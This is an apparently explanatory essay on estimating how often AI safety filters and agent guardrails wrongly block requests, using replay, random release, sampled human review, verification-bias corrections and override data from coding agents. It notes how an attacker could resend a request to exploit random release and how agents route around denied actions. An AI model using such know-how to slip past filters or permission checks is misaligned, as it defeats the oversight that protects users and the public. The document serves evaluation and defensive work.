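| | New filter blocks | New filter passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old filter blocks | 380 | 120 |
| Old filter passes | 40 | 999,460 |

The filters disagree on 160 requests. Of the 120 that only the old filter blocks, reviewers find that 108 should pass and 12 are harmful. Of the 40 that only the new filter blocks, 25 should pass and 15 are harmful. The new filter therefore wrongly blocks 83 fewer requests (108 minus 25) and catches three more harmful ones (15 minus 12). The reviewers need to read only these 160 requests instead of all 540 that at least one filter blocks.

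They can skip the other 380 because both filters made those blocks, so they cancel out of the comparison. As a result, the replay measures the difference in wrong blocks between the filters but not the total for either. If all 380 shared blocks were correct, the old filter would have made 108 wrong blocks and the new one 25. If all 380 were wrong, the totals would be 488 and 405. The true totals in the example are 350 and 267, but the review doesn't show this. A deployer can therefore learn that the new filter is better but little about whether its error rate is acceptable.

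A fair replay of logged requests through a new filter needs everything the old filter received, including earlier messages, attached files and the account's access tier. It also needs the old filter's score and threshold, and the versions of the filter and the policy. If the deployer stored only the last message, some disagreements between the two filters will come from missing context.

Even a complete log comes from traffic that the old filter shaped. The filter cut some conversations short, and users who learned that certain questions fail have probably stopped asking them. A more lenient filter would receive requests that aren't in the log. Also, if the new filter checks answers as well as requests, it can't fully score a request that the old filter blocked before the model replied.

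### Generating the withheld answer

The deployer can fill that gap by having the model answer the blocked request and a reviewer judge the answer, which the user never receives. The two-threshold version of Jev described earlier does something similar for middling scores, but the user gets the answer if it passes.

Cunningham and colleagues did the equivalent with attacks. They took about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the safeguards and had a language model grade each complete answer for harm, even if the classifier would have cut it off partway. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. They therefore had both the classifier's decision and the answer users would have received without it. Their data can reveal missed attacks but provides little information about wrong blocks. To measure those, a deployer would need to do the same with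 ordinary blocked requests.

The private answer is most useful when the request is ambiguous. Someone who asks how to disable a smoke detector may just want to stop it beeping, and the model may reply with instructions for changing the battery. With private answers, we can also separate the filter's effect from the model's own refusals. If the model would have declined 40 of the 350 wrongly blocked requests anyway, all 350 are still wrong blocks under the policy, but removing the filter would get only 310 of them answered.

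Besides the filter's score, threshold and versions, the log has to include the model's version, instructions and sampling settings, because the same request can produce different answers. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a single private answer will look harmless 90% of the time, and five will all look harmless 59% of the time.

A block can be correct even if the answer would have been harmless. Under a rule like the one Sandoval and Topcu tested, the assistant breaks the policy merely by agreeing to help. The deployer also doesn't learn what the user would have asked next. Agents are harder to evaluate this way because actions such as sending an email or deleting a database have real effects, and a simulation may behave differently from the real system. For requests about weapons, the deployer would be producing and storing the text that the filter exists to prevent.

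### Releasing a few blocks at random

The most direct way to learn what would happen if a request were not blocked is to let it through. The deployer has to choose these requests at random, because letting through only those that look harmless would make blocked requests seem safer than they are.

In the running example, 400 of the 500 blocks score low enough to be eligible for release. The deployer releases 20 of them (5%), and 16 prove benign. Each released request represents 20 eligible ones, so about 320 of the 400 blocks were wrong.

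In general, let $p_i$ be the probability of release for blocked request $i$, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the block was wrong and 0 if it was right. If $R$ is the set of released requests, the estimated number of wrong blocks is

$$\hat{W} = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{w_i}{p_i} = \frac{16}{0.05} = 320$$

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the basic form of inverse-probability weighting. It is right on average because each wrong block adds $1/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. This requires $p_i$ to be above zero, so the estimate doesn't cover the other 100 blocks, which had no chance of release. The false share of blocks would be 320 / 500, or 64%, if all 100 were correct, and 420 / 500, or 84%, if all 100 were wrong. The true value in the example, 70%, is inside this range.

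Twenty releases are too few for a precise estimate. With 16 benign out of 20, an exact 95% interval for the benign share runs from about 56% to 94%, which widens the range for the false share to between 45% and 95%. After a month of similar days, with 480 benign out of 600, the range would narrow to roughly 61% to 87%. It will always span at least 20 percentage points, because the 100 high-scoring blocks remain unmeasured.

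Releasing each eligible request independently with 5% probability adds further noise, because the number released varies. On some days, 25 requests might be released instead of 20. If 20 of the 25 prove benign, the formula gives 20 / 0.05 = 400, which would make every eligible block wrong even though five of the released requests were harmful. The deployer knows that exactly 400 blocks were eligible, so it can get a better estimate by multiplying 400 by the benign share of the released requests, 20 / 25, which gives 320 again. In this example, that more than halves the typical error.

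The log needs the score, the threshold, both versions, the filter's original decision, the decision the system carried out, and the probability of release at that moment. The weights are calculated from that probability. If someone had raised the release rate from 5% to 10% without recording it, the same 16 benign requests would still produce an estimate of 320 wrong blocks, when the correct estimate would be 160.

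In courts, some of this variation arises without deliberate randomisation, because one judge releases defendants whom another would detain. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) summarises the method in *The Selective Labels Problem* as using disagreement between decision-makers who handle overlapping groups of cases. A single filter with a fixed threshold always treats the same score the same way, so the deployer has to create the variation.

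To find out only whether the policy allowed the blocked requests, a reviewer can read a random sample of them without the deployer releasing any. The same formula applies, with $p_i$ as the probability of review. Releasing requests adds evidence about what users do with the answers.

### Payment fraud

The payment company Stripe has used random release to check its fraud filter, Radar. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, explains the method with invented numbers. In the example, Radar scores each payment and blocks those above 50. If 100,000 payments score above 50 and Stripe lets a random 5% of them through, it can observe 5,000 outcomes. If 1,000 of those payments prove legitimate, about 20% of the blocks were wrong.

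Allowing a flat 5% is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, while one with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the probability of allowing a payment as its score rises, down to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. Each allowed payment still counts with weight $1/p_i$. Engineers can use one such log to test any number of new models or thresholds, whereas a live A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

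Insurers have the opposite incentive, since investigating a claim doesn't let any fraud through. They typically investigate the most suspicious claims, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can give them a wrong picture of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with higher odds for more suspicious ones.

Very small release probabilities make the estimates unstable. A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of release carries a weight of 10,000. When Stripe first tracked its error rates over a rolling 90 days, the estimates jumped as single payments like this entered or left the window. A guardrail would have the same problem. If the deployer in the running example released 1% of its 100 daily high-scoring blocks, it would release about one a day. On a day with one release, the estimate for the whole group would be either zero wrong blocks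 or 100.

Repeated attempts are another problem because they aren't independent. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat advises releasing or blocking the whole session together. Deciding each attempt separately would also make a guardrail less secure. If every attempt has a 5% chance of release, an attacker who sends the same request 14 times has a better than even chance of getting through, and 59 attempts raise the chance above 95%. Making one random draw per account would prevent this unless the attacker opens more accounts.

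Stripe's *How we built it* has since put Radar's false positive rate at 0.1% of legitimate payments and the fraud rate at around one payment in 1,000. Out of every 1,000 payments, Radar would then wrongly block about one and correctly block at most about one, so at least half of its blocks would be wrong even if it caught every fraud. The fraud rate is only an order-of-magnitude figure, and at two frauds per 1,000 the minimum would be a third.

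### Credit scoring

Lenders have worked on the same problem for decades. They call it "reject inference", inferring how rejected applicants would have repaid, and they usually have to guess from the applicants they accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues could check such guesses because the lender Monedo had approved 1,967 randomly chosen applications for small loans in Spain. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the normal way.

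The published counts of 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications don't let us calculate what share of rejected applicants would have repaid. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, only 58% of that combined pool would have gone bad, which is lower than the rate in the random sample, so the sample must reflect a different mix of applicants. Elsewhere the paper gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. With that range, and 39% of accepted loans going bad, between 16% and 27% of rejected applicants would have repaid. This share is the lender's equivalent of the false share of blocks, and it is sensitive to the acceptance rate, which should have been logged.

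Reject inference helped only modestly. The researchers' own method, which labels selected rejected applicants and adds them to the training data, raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. They had more success estimating how well a model would perform. They drew each rejected applicant's outcome at random, using the default probability from an earlier scoring model, and averaged over many draws. This cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. Reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble the whole population gave an error of 0.128, no better than ignoring the rejected ones.

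A guardrail deployer could apply the successful approach to its 100 unmeasured blocks. If the filter's scores gave those blocks an average probability of harm of 90%, the deployer would estimate that 10 of them were wrong and put the false share at 330 / 500, or 66%. The actual number in the example is 30, so the estimated share would be four percentage points too low. The deployer could not know this without a random sample from the group. Kozodoi and colleagues could tell which methods worked only because they had the 1,967 random loans.

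### Fraud comes back, but most misuse does not

Random release works well for payments because cardholders eventually dispute charges they don't recognize, and each dispute (a chargeback) identifies the exact payment. This can take weeks, so Stripe waits about 60 days before using payments to train or test a model. After that, a payment without a chargeback is probably legitimate.

Misuse of an AI system rarely leaves such a trail. The victim of a scam may never learn that a language model wrote the message, and has no record of which request produced it. So the lack of a complaint about a released request is weak evidence that the request was harmless.

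This can bias the estimate badly. Four of the 20 released requests in the example were harmful. If the deployer learns of only one of them, 19 look benign, and the formula gives 19 / 0.05 = 380 wrong blocks. The range for the false share becomes 76% to 96%, which no longer contains the true 70%. The weights don't help, because they correct for which requests the deployer released, not for unreported harm.

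*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a medical study on predicting acute heart problems, shows a related limit in a simulation where part of the outcome is unrelated to the observed features. Weighting the tested cases by those features made no difference. Performance improved with "oracle" weights that also accounted for another variable, but a deployer can only weight by what its log contains.

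To judge whether the 16 requests were benign, someone has to read each request, the answer and whatever the user did next, and compare them with the policy. The deployer can also watch for later signs of abuse from the same account, but their absence is only weak evidence that the request was benign.

### When release is unacceptable

Releasing 20 requests a day lets through four harmful ones, or about 120 a month, in addition to the 50 a day that the filter already misses. For minor violations, this may be acceptable in order to get a measurement. Manapat calls it a budget, giving the example of a risk team that agrees to incur $10,000 of fraud a month for testing. Such a budget makes sense for losses that a company can cap and repay, but not for help with a chemical weapon, where one released answer could do more damage than any estimate is worth.

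Even some ordinary security decisions are too risky to leave unenforced. In *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, Bursztein (2018) discusses systems that decide whether to return a locked account to someone who claims to own it, and writes that letting a hacker in "is not an option". Avoiding that means sometimes turning away the real owner.

The score alone is a poor guide to which blocks are safe to release, because it measures how likely a violation is, not how bad it would be. A request with a 50% chance of seeking help with a weapon is far more dangerous to release than one with a 90% chance of being an insult. The deployer should exclude the most serious categories first and use the score only within the remaining ones. For the excluded categories, $p_i$ is zero at every score, so random release can't measure their wrong blocks.

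## Sampled review: judging a random set of decisions

In sampled review, the deployer draws decisions at random from the log and has people judge each one against the written policy. The deployer doesn't have to release any blocked requests, so this works even for requests about weapons and for the 100 high-scoring blocks that random release left unmeasured in the running example. The weak point is the reviewers, who disagree with each other, often lack facts about the user, and tend to go along with the filter if they can see its decision.

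### From the log to a verdict

The deployer first has to define the population, meaning the set of decisions the estimate will describe, such as all requests that one version of the filter blocked on one day. It then uses a random number generator to draw a sample from the complete list. Taking the first 100 blocks of the morning is easier, but it over-represents users in countries where people are awake at that hour.

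For each case, the reviewer needs the whole conversation up to the decision and any other context required for a fair replay. The reviewer should not see the filter's score or verdict. A reviewer whose queue contains only blocked requests will still know the verdict, so the deployer can mix in requests that the filter let through, preferably ones that scored just below the threshold. Randomly chosen passes would do little to hide the verdict, because a recipe question, for example, stands out among questions about exploits.

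*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) uses a similar blind design to check an automated judge of images. The researchers drew seven images from each combination of experimental condition and automatic score, 168 in all. Four annotators labelled the images without seeing the score or the condition, and the researchers reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Reviewers also need a way to answer "cannot tell". *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for reducing needless refusals, gave annotators a "Not Sure" option but told them to use it rarely. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the two annotators discussed ambiguous cases and labelled them non-harmful. The rule for unclear cases affects the estimate. Suppose reviewers of 100 blocks mark 63 as wrong, 27 as correct and 10 as unclear. The false share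 is 73% if the unclear ones count as harmless and 63% if they count as harmful. Dropping them gives 70% (63 of 90), which holds for all 100 blocks only if the unclear cases split the same way as the clear ones. It is safer to report the whole range, 63% to 73%.

Ideally, two reviewers judge each case separately and then settle any disagreements, with a third person if necessary. The deployer should keep the original answers, because frequent disagreement is a reason to trust the final answers less. How often reviewers agree depends a lot on the question. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 100 exchanges and agreed every time on whether the model had complied with the request, which is a much easier question than whether it should have complied.

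### How many blocks to read

Suppose reviewers judge 100 of the 500 blocks in the running example and find 70 wrong. The estimated false share is 70%, with a 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) of about 60% to 78%, or 302 to 390 wrong blocks. Since nearly all of the million requests should have passed, the corresponding interval for the false positive rate is about 0.030% to 0.039%.

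The estimate's precision depends much more on the number of blocks reviewed than on the total number of blocks. To estimate the false share to within five percentage points, reviewers would need to read about 200 of one day's 500 blocks, but only about 320 of a month's 15,000. If each review takes five minutes and two people review every block, the month's sample takes about 53 hours.

Sampling from all traffic instead would waste almost all of the reviewers' effort. The filter blocks only one request in 2,000, so a random sample of 2,000 requests contains one blocked request on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Collecting 100 blocked requests this way would take about 200,000 reviews. The deployer already knows which requests the filter blocked, so it can sample those directly.

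A hundred reviews give less precise estimates when the deployer splits them by user group to see who is wrongly blocked. Suppose security engineers account for 310 of the 500 blocks, 300 of them wrong. A typical sample of 100 would then contain 62 of their blocks, 60 of them wrong, and 38 blocks from everyone else, 10 of them wrong. The false share is about 97% for the engineers and 26% for the others. The estimate for the others is based on only 38 cases, so its interval is wide, from 15% to 42%.

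### Reading more of the uncertain cases

If nearly all high-scoring blocks are correct, the deployer learns very little from reading many of them. It can learn more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on the score range where the verdicts vary, often just above the threshold.

Take a different filter that also blocks 500 requests a day. Of these, 200 score just above the threshold and half of them are wrong. The other 300 score much higher and only six are wrong. The true false share is 106 / 500, or about 21%. Here are three ways of spending 100 reviews:

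| Design | Reviews just above threshold | Reviews of high scores | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | About 40 | About 60 | ±8.0 points |
| Sizes fixed in proportion | 40 | 60 | ±6.6 points |
| More near the threshold | 70 | 30 | ±5.6 points |

The last design is about as precise as a simple random sample of 200. The margins of error don't include the small further gain in precision from reading a sizeable part of a finite list.

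The results need weights, as they did with random release. Each review near the threshold stands for 200 / 70, or about 2.9 blocks, and each review of a high score stands for 10. If reviewers find 35 wrong blocks in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 100 + 10 = 110 wrong blocks, a false share of 22%. Without weights, the false share would be 36%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many borderline cases.

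The best split follows a rule called Neyman allocation. If band $h$ contains $N_h$ blocks and a share $q_h$ of them are wrong, the number of reviews should be

$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{q_h(1-q_h)}$$

The square root is largest when half the blocks are wrong and zero when all or none are. For this filter, the products are 100 and 42, which gives the split of 70 to 30.

Scores are less helpful for the filter in the running example, where 320 of the 400 lower-scoring blocks and 30 of the 100 higher-scoring ones are wrong. Both bands are mixed, and the rule assigns 78 reviews to the lower band and 22 to the higher one, almost the same as their shares of the blocks. The margin shrinks only from 9.0 points to 8.1. Dividing the blocks by account type works much better, because nearly all of the engineers' blocks are wrong. With 40 reviews for the engineers and 60 for everyone else, the margin is 5.4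 points. A deployer doesn't know in advance what share of each group's blocks is wrong, but a small pilot sample is enough for a rough split.

### When only suspicious cases get checked

Reviewing a sample of blocked requests gives a good estimate of how many were blocked wrongly, but to measure how many harmful requests got through, the deployer also has to review some of the allowed requests. Most organisations review a much larger share of blocked requests than of allowed ones, so pooling the two sets of reviews distorts both error rates.

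Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually biopsy patients with abnormal scans but not those with normal ones. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes a test look better than it is at catching disease and worse than it is at clearing healthy people. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

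In the running example, suppose reviewers judge 100 of the blocks and, with a heroic effort, 20,000 of the requests that passed:

| | Reviewed: harmful | Reviewed: should pass | Reviewed: total | All decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 30 | 70 | 100 | 500 |
| Let through | 1 | 19,999 | 20,000 | 999,500 |

If calculated from the reviewed cases alone, the false positive rate would be 70 / 20,069, or 0.35%, which is ten times the true rate. The detection rate would be 30 / 31, or 97%, when it is really 75%. Both estimates are too high because reviewers read one block in five but only one pass in 50.

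Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It takes the proportions found among the reviewed cases and applies them to all cases with the same test result. Let $B$ be the number of blocks and $A$ the number of requests let through. Let $q_B$ and $q_A$ be the shares of *reviewed* blocks and *reviewed* passes that should have passed. Then

$$f = \frac{B\,q_B}{B\,q_B + A\,q_A} = \frac{350}{350 + 999{,}450} \approx 0.035\%$$

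$$d = \frac{B(1-q_B)}{B(1-q_B) + A(1-q_A)} = \frac{150}{150 + 50} = 75\%$$

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical medical example in which correcting for verification bias reverses the conclusion. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Biopsies of 75 of them find disease in 50. The other 400 patients have a normal scan, and biopsies of 40 of them find disease in five. Based on the biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to catch 91% of disease and correctly clear 58% of healthy people. After the correction, these figures are 57% and 91%.

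The correction assumes that only the guardrail's decision influenced which cases were reviewed. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". Random draws from the blocks and from the passes satisfy this by design, but escalated cases usually don't. Suppose 350 of 500 blocks are wrong. If support staff forward the blocks that look most absurd, reviewers might find 95 of 100 wrong, and the formula would estimate 475 wrong blocks. If the security team forwards the ones that look most like attacks, reviewers might find only 40 of 100 wrong, and the estimate would be 200. If the log records why each case went to review, the deployer can apply the formula separately for each reason, but the result still depends on the cases within each group being typical.

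The correction is also unstable when reviewers find very few missed cases. In the medical example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 with normal scans raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but five repetitions on the same data gave corrected values from 0.55 to 0.85.

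This seriously affects the measurement of missed harm but barely affects the measurement of wrong blocks. If the 20,000 reviewed passes in the running example had happened to contain no harmful requests, the estimated detection rate would be 100%, and with two it would be 60%. The false positive rate would be 0.035% in both cases, because the number of legitimate requests that passed barely changes. A deployer who only wants the false positive rate can skip the 20,000 reviews.

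The formula extends to more complicated filters. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* adds a row for "suspect" results, which would suit a guardrail that holds intermediate scores for a second check. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests, which could apply to three filters on the same traffic.

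None of these versions helps if different groups get different kinds of review. Suppose a specialist reads every sampled block for ten minutes while a contractor skims the passes. The contractor will overlook some of the harm that the filter missed, so the filter will seem to catch a larger share of harm than it does.

### Where reviewers go wrong

All of these intervals assume that the reviewers are right. Suppose they uphold 20% of the wrong blocks and overturn 5% of the correct ones. In a typical sample of 100 blocks, 70 of which are wrong, they would judge about 57 or 58 to be wrong. The 95% interval would run from about 48% to 67%, which excludes the true rate of 70%. Reviewing more blocks would narrow the interval but not correct this error.

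Disagreement between reviewers is the easiest sign of such errors to measure. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The four annotators in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* reached a kappa of only 0.35, and some were much stricter than others. Agreement doesn't rule out errors, though, because two reviewers can make the same mistake.

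In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons annotators disagree about safety: they may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or they may hold different values. The researchers fitted simple, readable models to each annotator's past labels to see which features of a conversation drove that person's verdicts. They applied the method to 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters misread the task and marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough.

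A guardrail reviewer could easily uphold a block because the conversation is unpleasant, even though the policy allows the request. Better instructions would help with that, but a vague policy has to be rewritten, and a majority vote hides which of these problems is present. Reviewers also make errors because they lack knowledge. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* used two annotators, both doctoral researchers in computer science, and one of them didn't recognise certain obscure harmful terms.

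*Paved with True Intents* (2026) has more encouraging results. Among 225 prompts with at least two annotators each, most disagreements were between neighbouring categories of harm, not between safe and harmful. Blocked requests are probably harder to judge. The filter has already let through most of the obviously safe prompts, so a larger share of those it blocks are borderline.

People who see an automated suggestion often adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label quotes from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, a majority of annotators who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81% to 87% when the suggestions were on screen. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.47 when graded against the labels made without suggestions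 and 0.79 against those made with them, although its answers were the same. A deployer who shows reviewers the filter's verdict therefore risks underestimating the false share, because reviewers may agree with the filter's mistakes.

The design of the review form can also bias the estimate. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures from company reports and told them the figures were the work of an AI. Participants who had to supply a correction with each rejection rejected fewer figures. So if marking a block as wrong opens a long form and marking it as correct doesn't, the estimate will probably be too low. Participants with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference.

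Whether participants caught an error depended most on its type. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. Most wrong blocks are of the second type.

Other studies find weaker effects. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators of hate speech agreed with each other about equally often with a model's hints (kappa 0.59) and without them (0.57). The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. That doesn't quite follow, because agreement between annotators can stay the same while their labels move towards the model's. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the habit of trusting automated output too much, and four that did not, all of which used experts doing tasks from their own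 field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Trained policy reviewers would probably resist the filter's verdict better than Schroeder's crowdworkers, but hiding it takes little effort.

Reviewers may misjudge a decision if they can't see its context. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 450 harmful-looking queries with a safe context and an unsafe one. About 21 people judged each version, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, and the context had a large effect on their verdicts. A reviewer who doesn't know that the sender is a hospital pharmacist may therefore uphold a block on a question about lethal doses, even though the policy allows the question.

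Missing context can also make reviewers too lenient. In *Safe for Whom?*, evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated the same health and finance advice as significantly safer than evaluators who knew the user's circumstances did. The deployer therefore can't assume that missing context always biases the estimate in the same direction.

With AI agents, the deciding fact may not be in the conversation. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents in companies, keeps a request the same and changes only the authorisation records behind it, or hides the deciding record. If the log contains only text, a human reviewer won't see these records. The deployer should save the relevant permissions with each decision, because an administrator may change them before the review.

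Hindsight can bias reviewers, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. If a reviewer knows that the police later arrested the account holder for fraud, an ordinary question about email templates starts to look like preparation for a scam. To judge a block under the written policy, the reviewer should see only what existed when the filter made its decision. If the deployer also wants to use later evidence, it can reveal that evidence after the first verdict and ask for a second.

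### Sampled review at Meta and Pinterest

Meta estimates how many of its removals are mistakes by sampling content it has acted on and labeling each item as violating or not. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of all content and incorrect removals at less than 0.1%. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. This means that under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram were mistakes, compared with 70% in the running example.

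Averages like these can hide higher error rates in some languages. Harrison Dupré (November 2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta staff had complained that the company's AI moderation often removes posts it shouldn't, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans in its latest tests. Both could be right, since Meta's figure is an average. Sampling each language separately would show whether they are.

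Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has published much more about its method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few. Pinterest instead gives each item a chance of selection roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. An item with a score of 0.9 is about nine times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular one with a score of 0.1. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that no item's chance is zero.

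If item $i$ in the sample has $C_i$ views and a selection probability of $p_i$ on each draw, and $Y_i$ is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for oversampling risky items. The risk score affects only which items get reviewed and never counts as a verdict. In three policy areas, samples drawn with this method contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

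Dobi and colleagues also show that a deployer can favor high-scoring items too heavily. In a simulation, multiplying by the risk score made the interval about 46% narrower, and squaring the score first narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. A few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. A worse risk score did less damage, widening the interval by up to 63% but introducing almost no bias.

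A language model labels the sample using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three human reviewers, and after launch it keeps sending them a random part of the sample. On test sets that experts had labelled, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score was within about 0.5%. Human reviewers also make mistakes, which is a good reason to use more than one. A majority of three scored 3.4 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another.

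The base-rate problem applies to labelling errors too. If human reviewers looking for missed harm in the running example wrongly labelled one legitimate request in 1,000 as harmful, they would report about 1,000 legitimate requests a day as missed harm, in addition to the 50 harmful requests that were really missed. Dobi and colleagues found that, in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in what people post explained more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error did, so larger samples alone would not have helped much.

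Pinterest's system measures how common harm is, not how often the company removes harmless posts. It samples only content that somebody viewed that day, so a post that Pinterest wrongly removed the day before can't enter the sample. In the running example, this would be like measuring the 50 harmful requests that get through, not the 350 wrong blocks. A guardrail deployer could use the same design to sample its blocks, with the same checks on the labeller. The weighting would help less, because wrong blocks are common among blocks, while violations are rare among views.

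## Human overrides: what a click-through proves

An override is a person's decision to let through something that the guardrail blocked or held for confirmation. Collecting overrides takes no extra work from the deployer, whereas sampled review takes up reviewers' time. But an override is weak evidence that the block was a mistake, because people let nearly everything through, including commands that would do serious damage.

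The best recent evidence on overrides comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Their guardrails mostly protect users from the agent's mistakes, so it makes sense to ask the user whether a blocked action should go ahead. Users blocked by a misuse filter can usually only appeal, because the filter protects other people from them, and someone misusing the system would override every correct block.

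### Prompts, blocks and exceptions

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. An approval seems to provide a label without extra work, because a filter that blocked the same action would have blocked something the user wanted. OpenAI has used approvals as labels. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it works freely. In a test on requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026, the reviewing agent accepted 99.1%.

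Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct blocks. The reviewing agent scored about 90% on OpenAI's synthetic tests of overeager behaviour. If one in 200 of the approved requests was dangerous and the agent caught 90% of those, half of its rejections would be correct.

An override after a block seems like better evidence, because the user has to find the blocked action. Anthropic lets Claude Code users open a list of recent denials and mark one for retry. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user's approval in Codex covers one retry of one exact action, and the reviewing agent can still deny the retry.

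Most blocks never reach a user who could override them, because the agent finds another way to do the task. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewing agent denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If any of those four denials were wrong, there would probably be no override in the log.

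An override can also be right even when the block was right. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block this, because the user never named that job. If the user then confirms that it is the right job, the action becomes authorised, but the block was still correct at the time.

An administrator can also add an exception, such as telling the filter to trust the company's own storage. Anthropic's documentation says that adding exceptions for a company's code-hosting organisation and main internal services resolves the most common false positives. But an exception changes the policy, so the past blocks it covers may have been correct under the old rules, even though it seems to label them all as wrong.

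Some exceptions are little better evidence of a false positive than a click. For example, Claude Code can draft a list of trusted destinations, partly from commands the agent ran recently, and the user must accept or discard the whole draft. The log should therefore record who added each exception and how, especially if the filter will later learn from these exceptions.

### What Claude Code users approve

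Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March), put the figure at 93%. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead of the user.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they can say no. But people can reject a plan because they want the feature built differently, rather than because it's dangerous.

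Their settings are more revealing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or another interpreter, which in practice means almost any command. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues likewise saw a sizeable minority of OpenAI users allow every command beginning with "python".

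A user who clicks "don't ask again" makes one decision, but if the log records every later command allowed by that rule as a separate approval, it could show a thousand approvals of commands that nobody read. Anthropic evidently doesn't treat such rules as proof of safety, since auto mode ignores the broadest ones.

### The test with 1,053 people

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the auto mode classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

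| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
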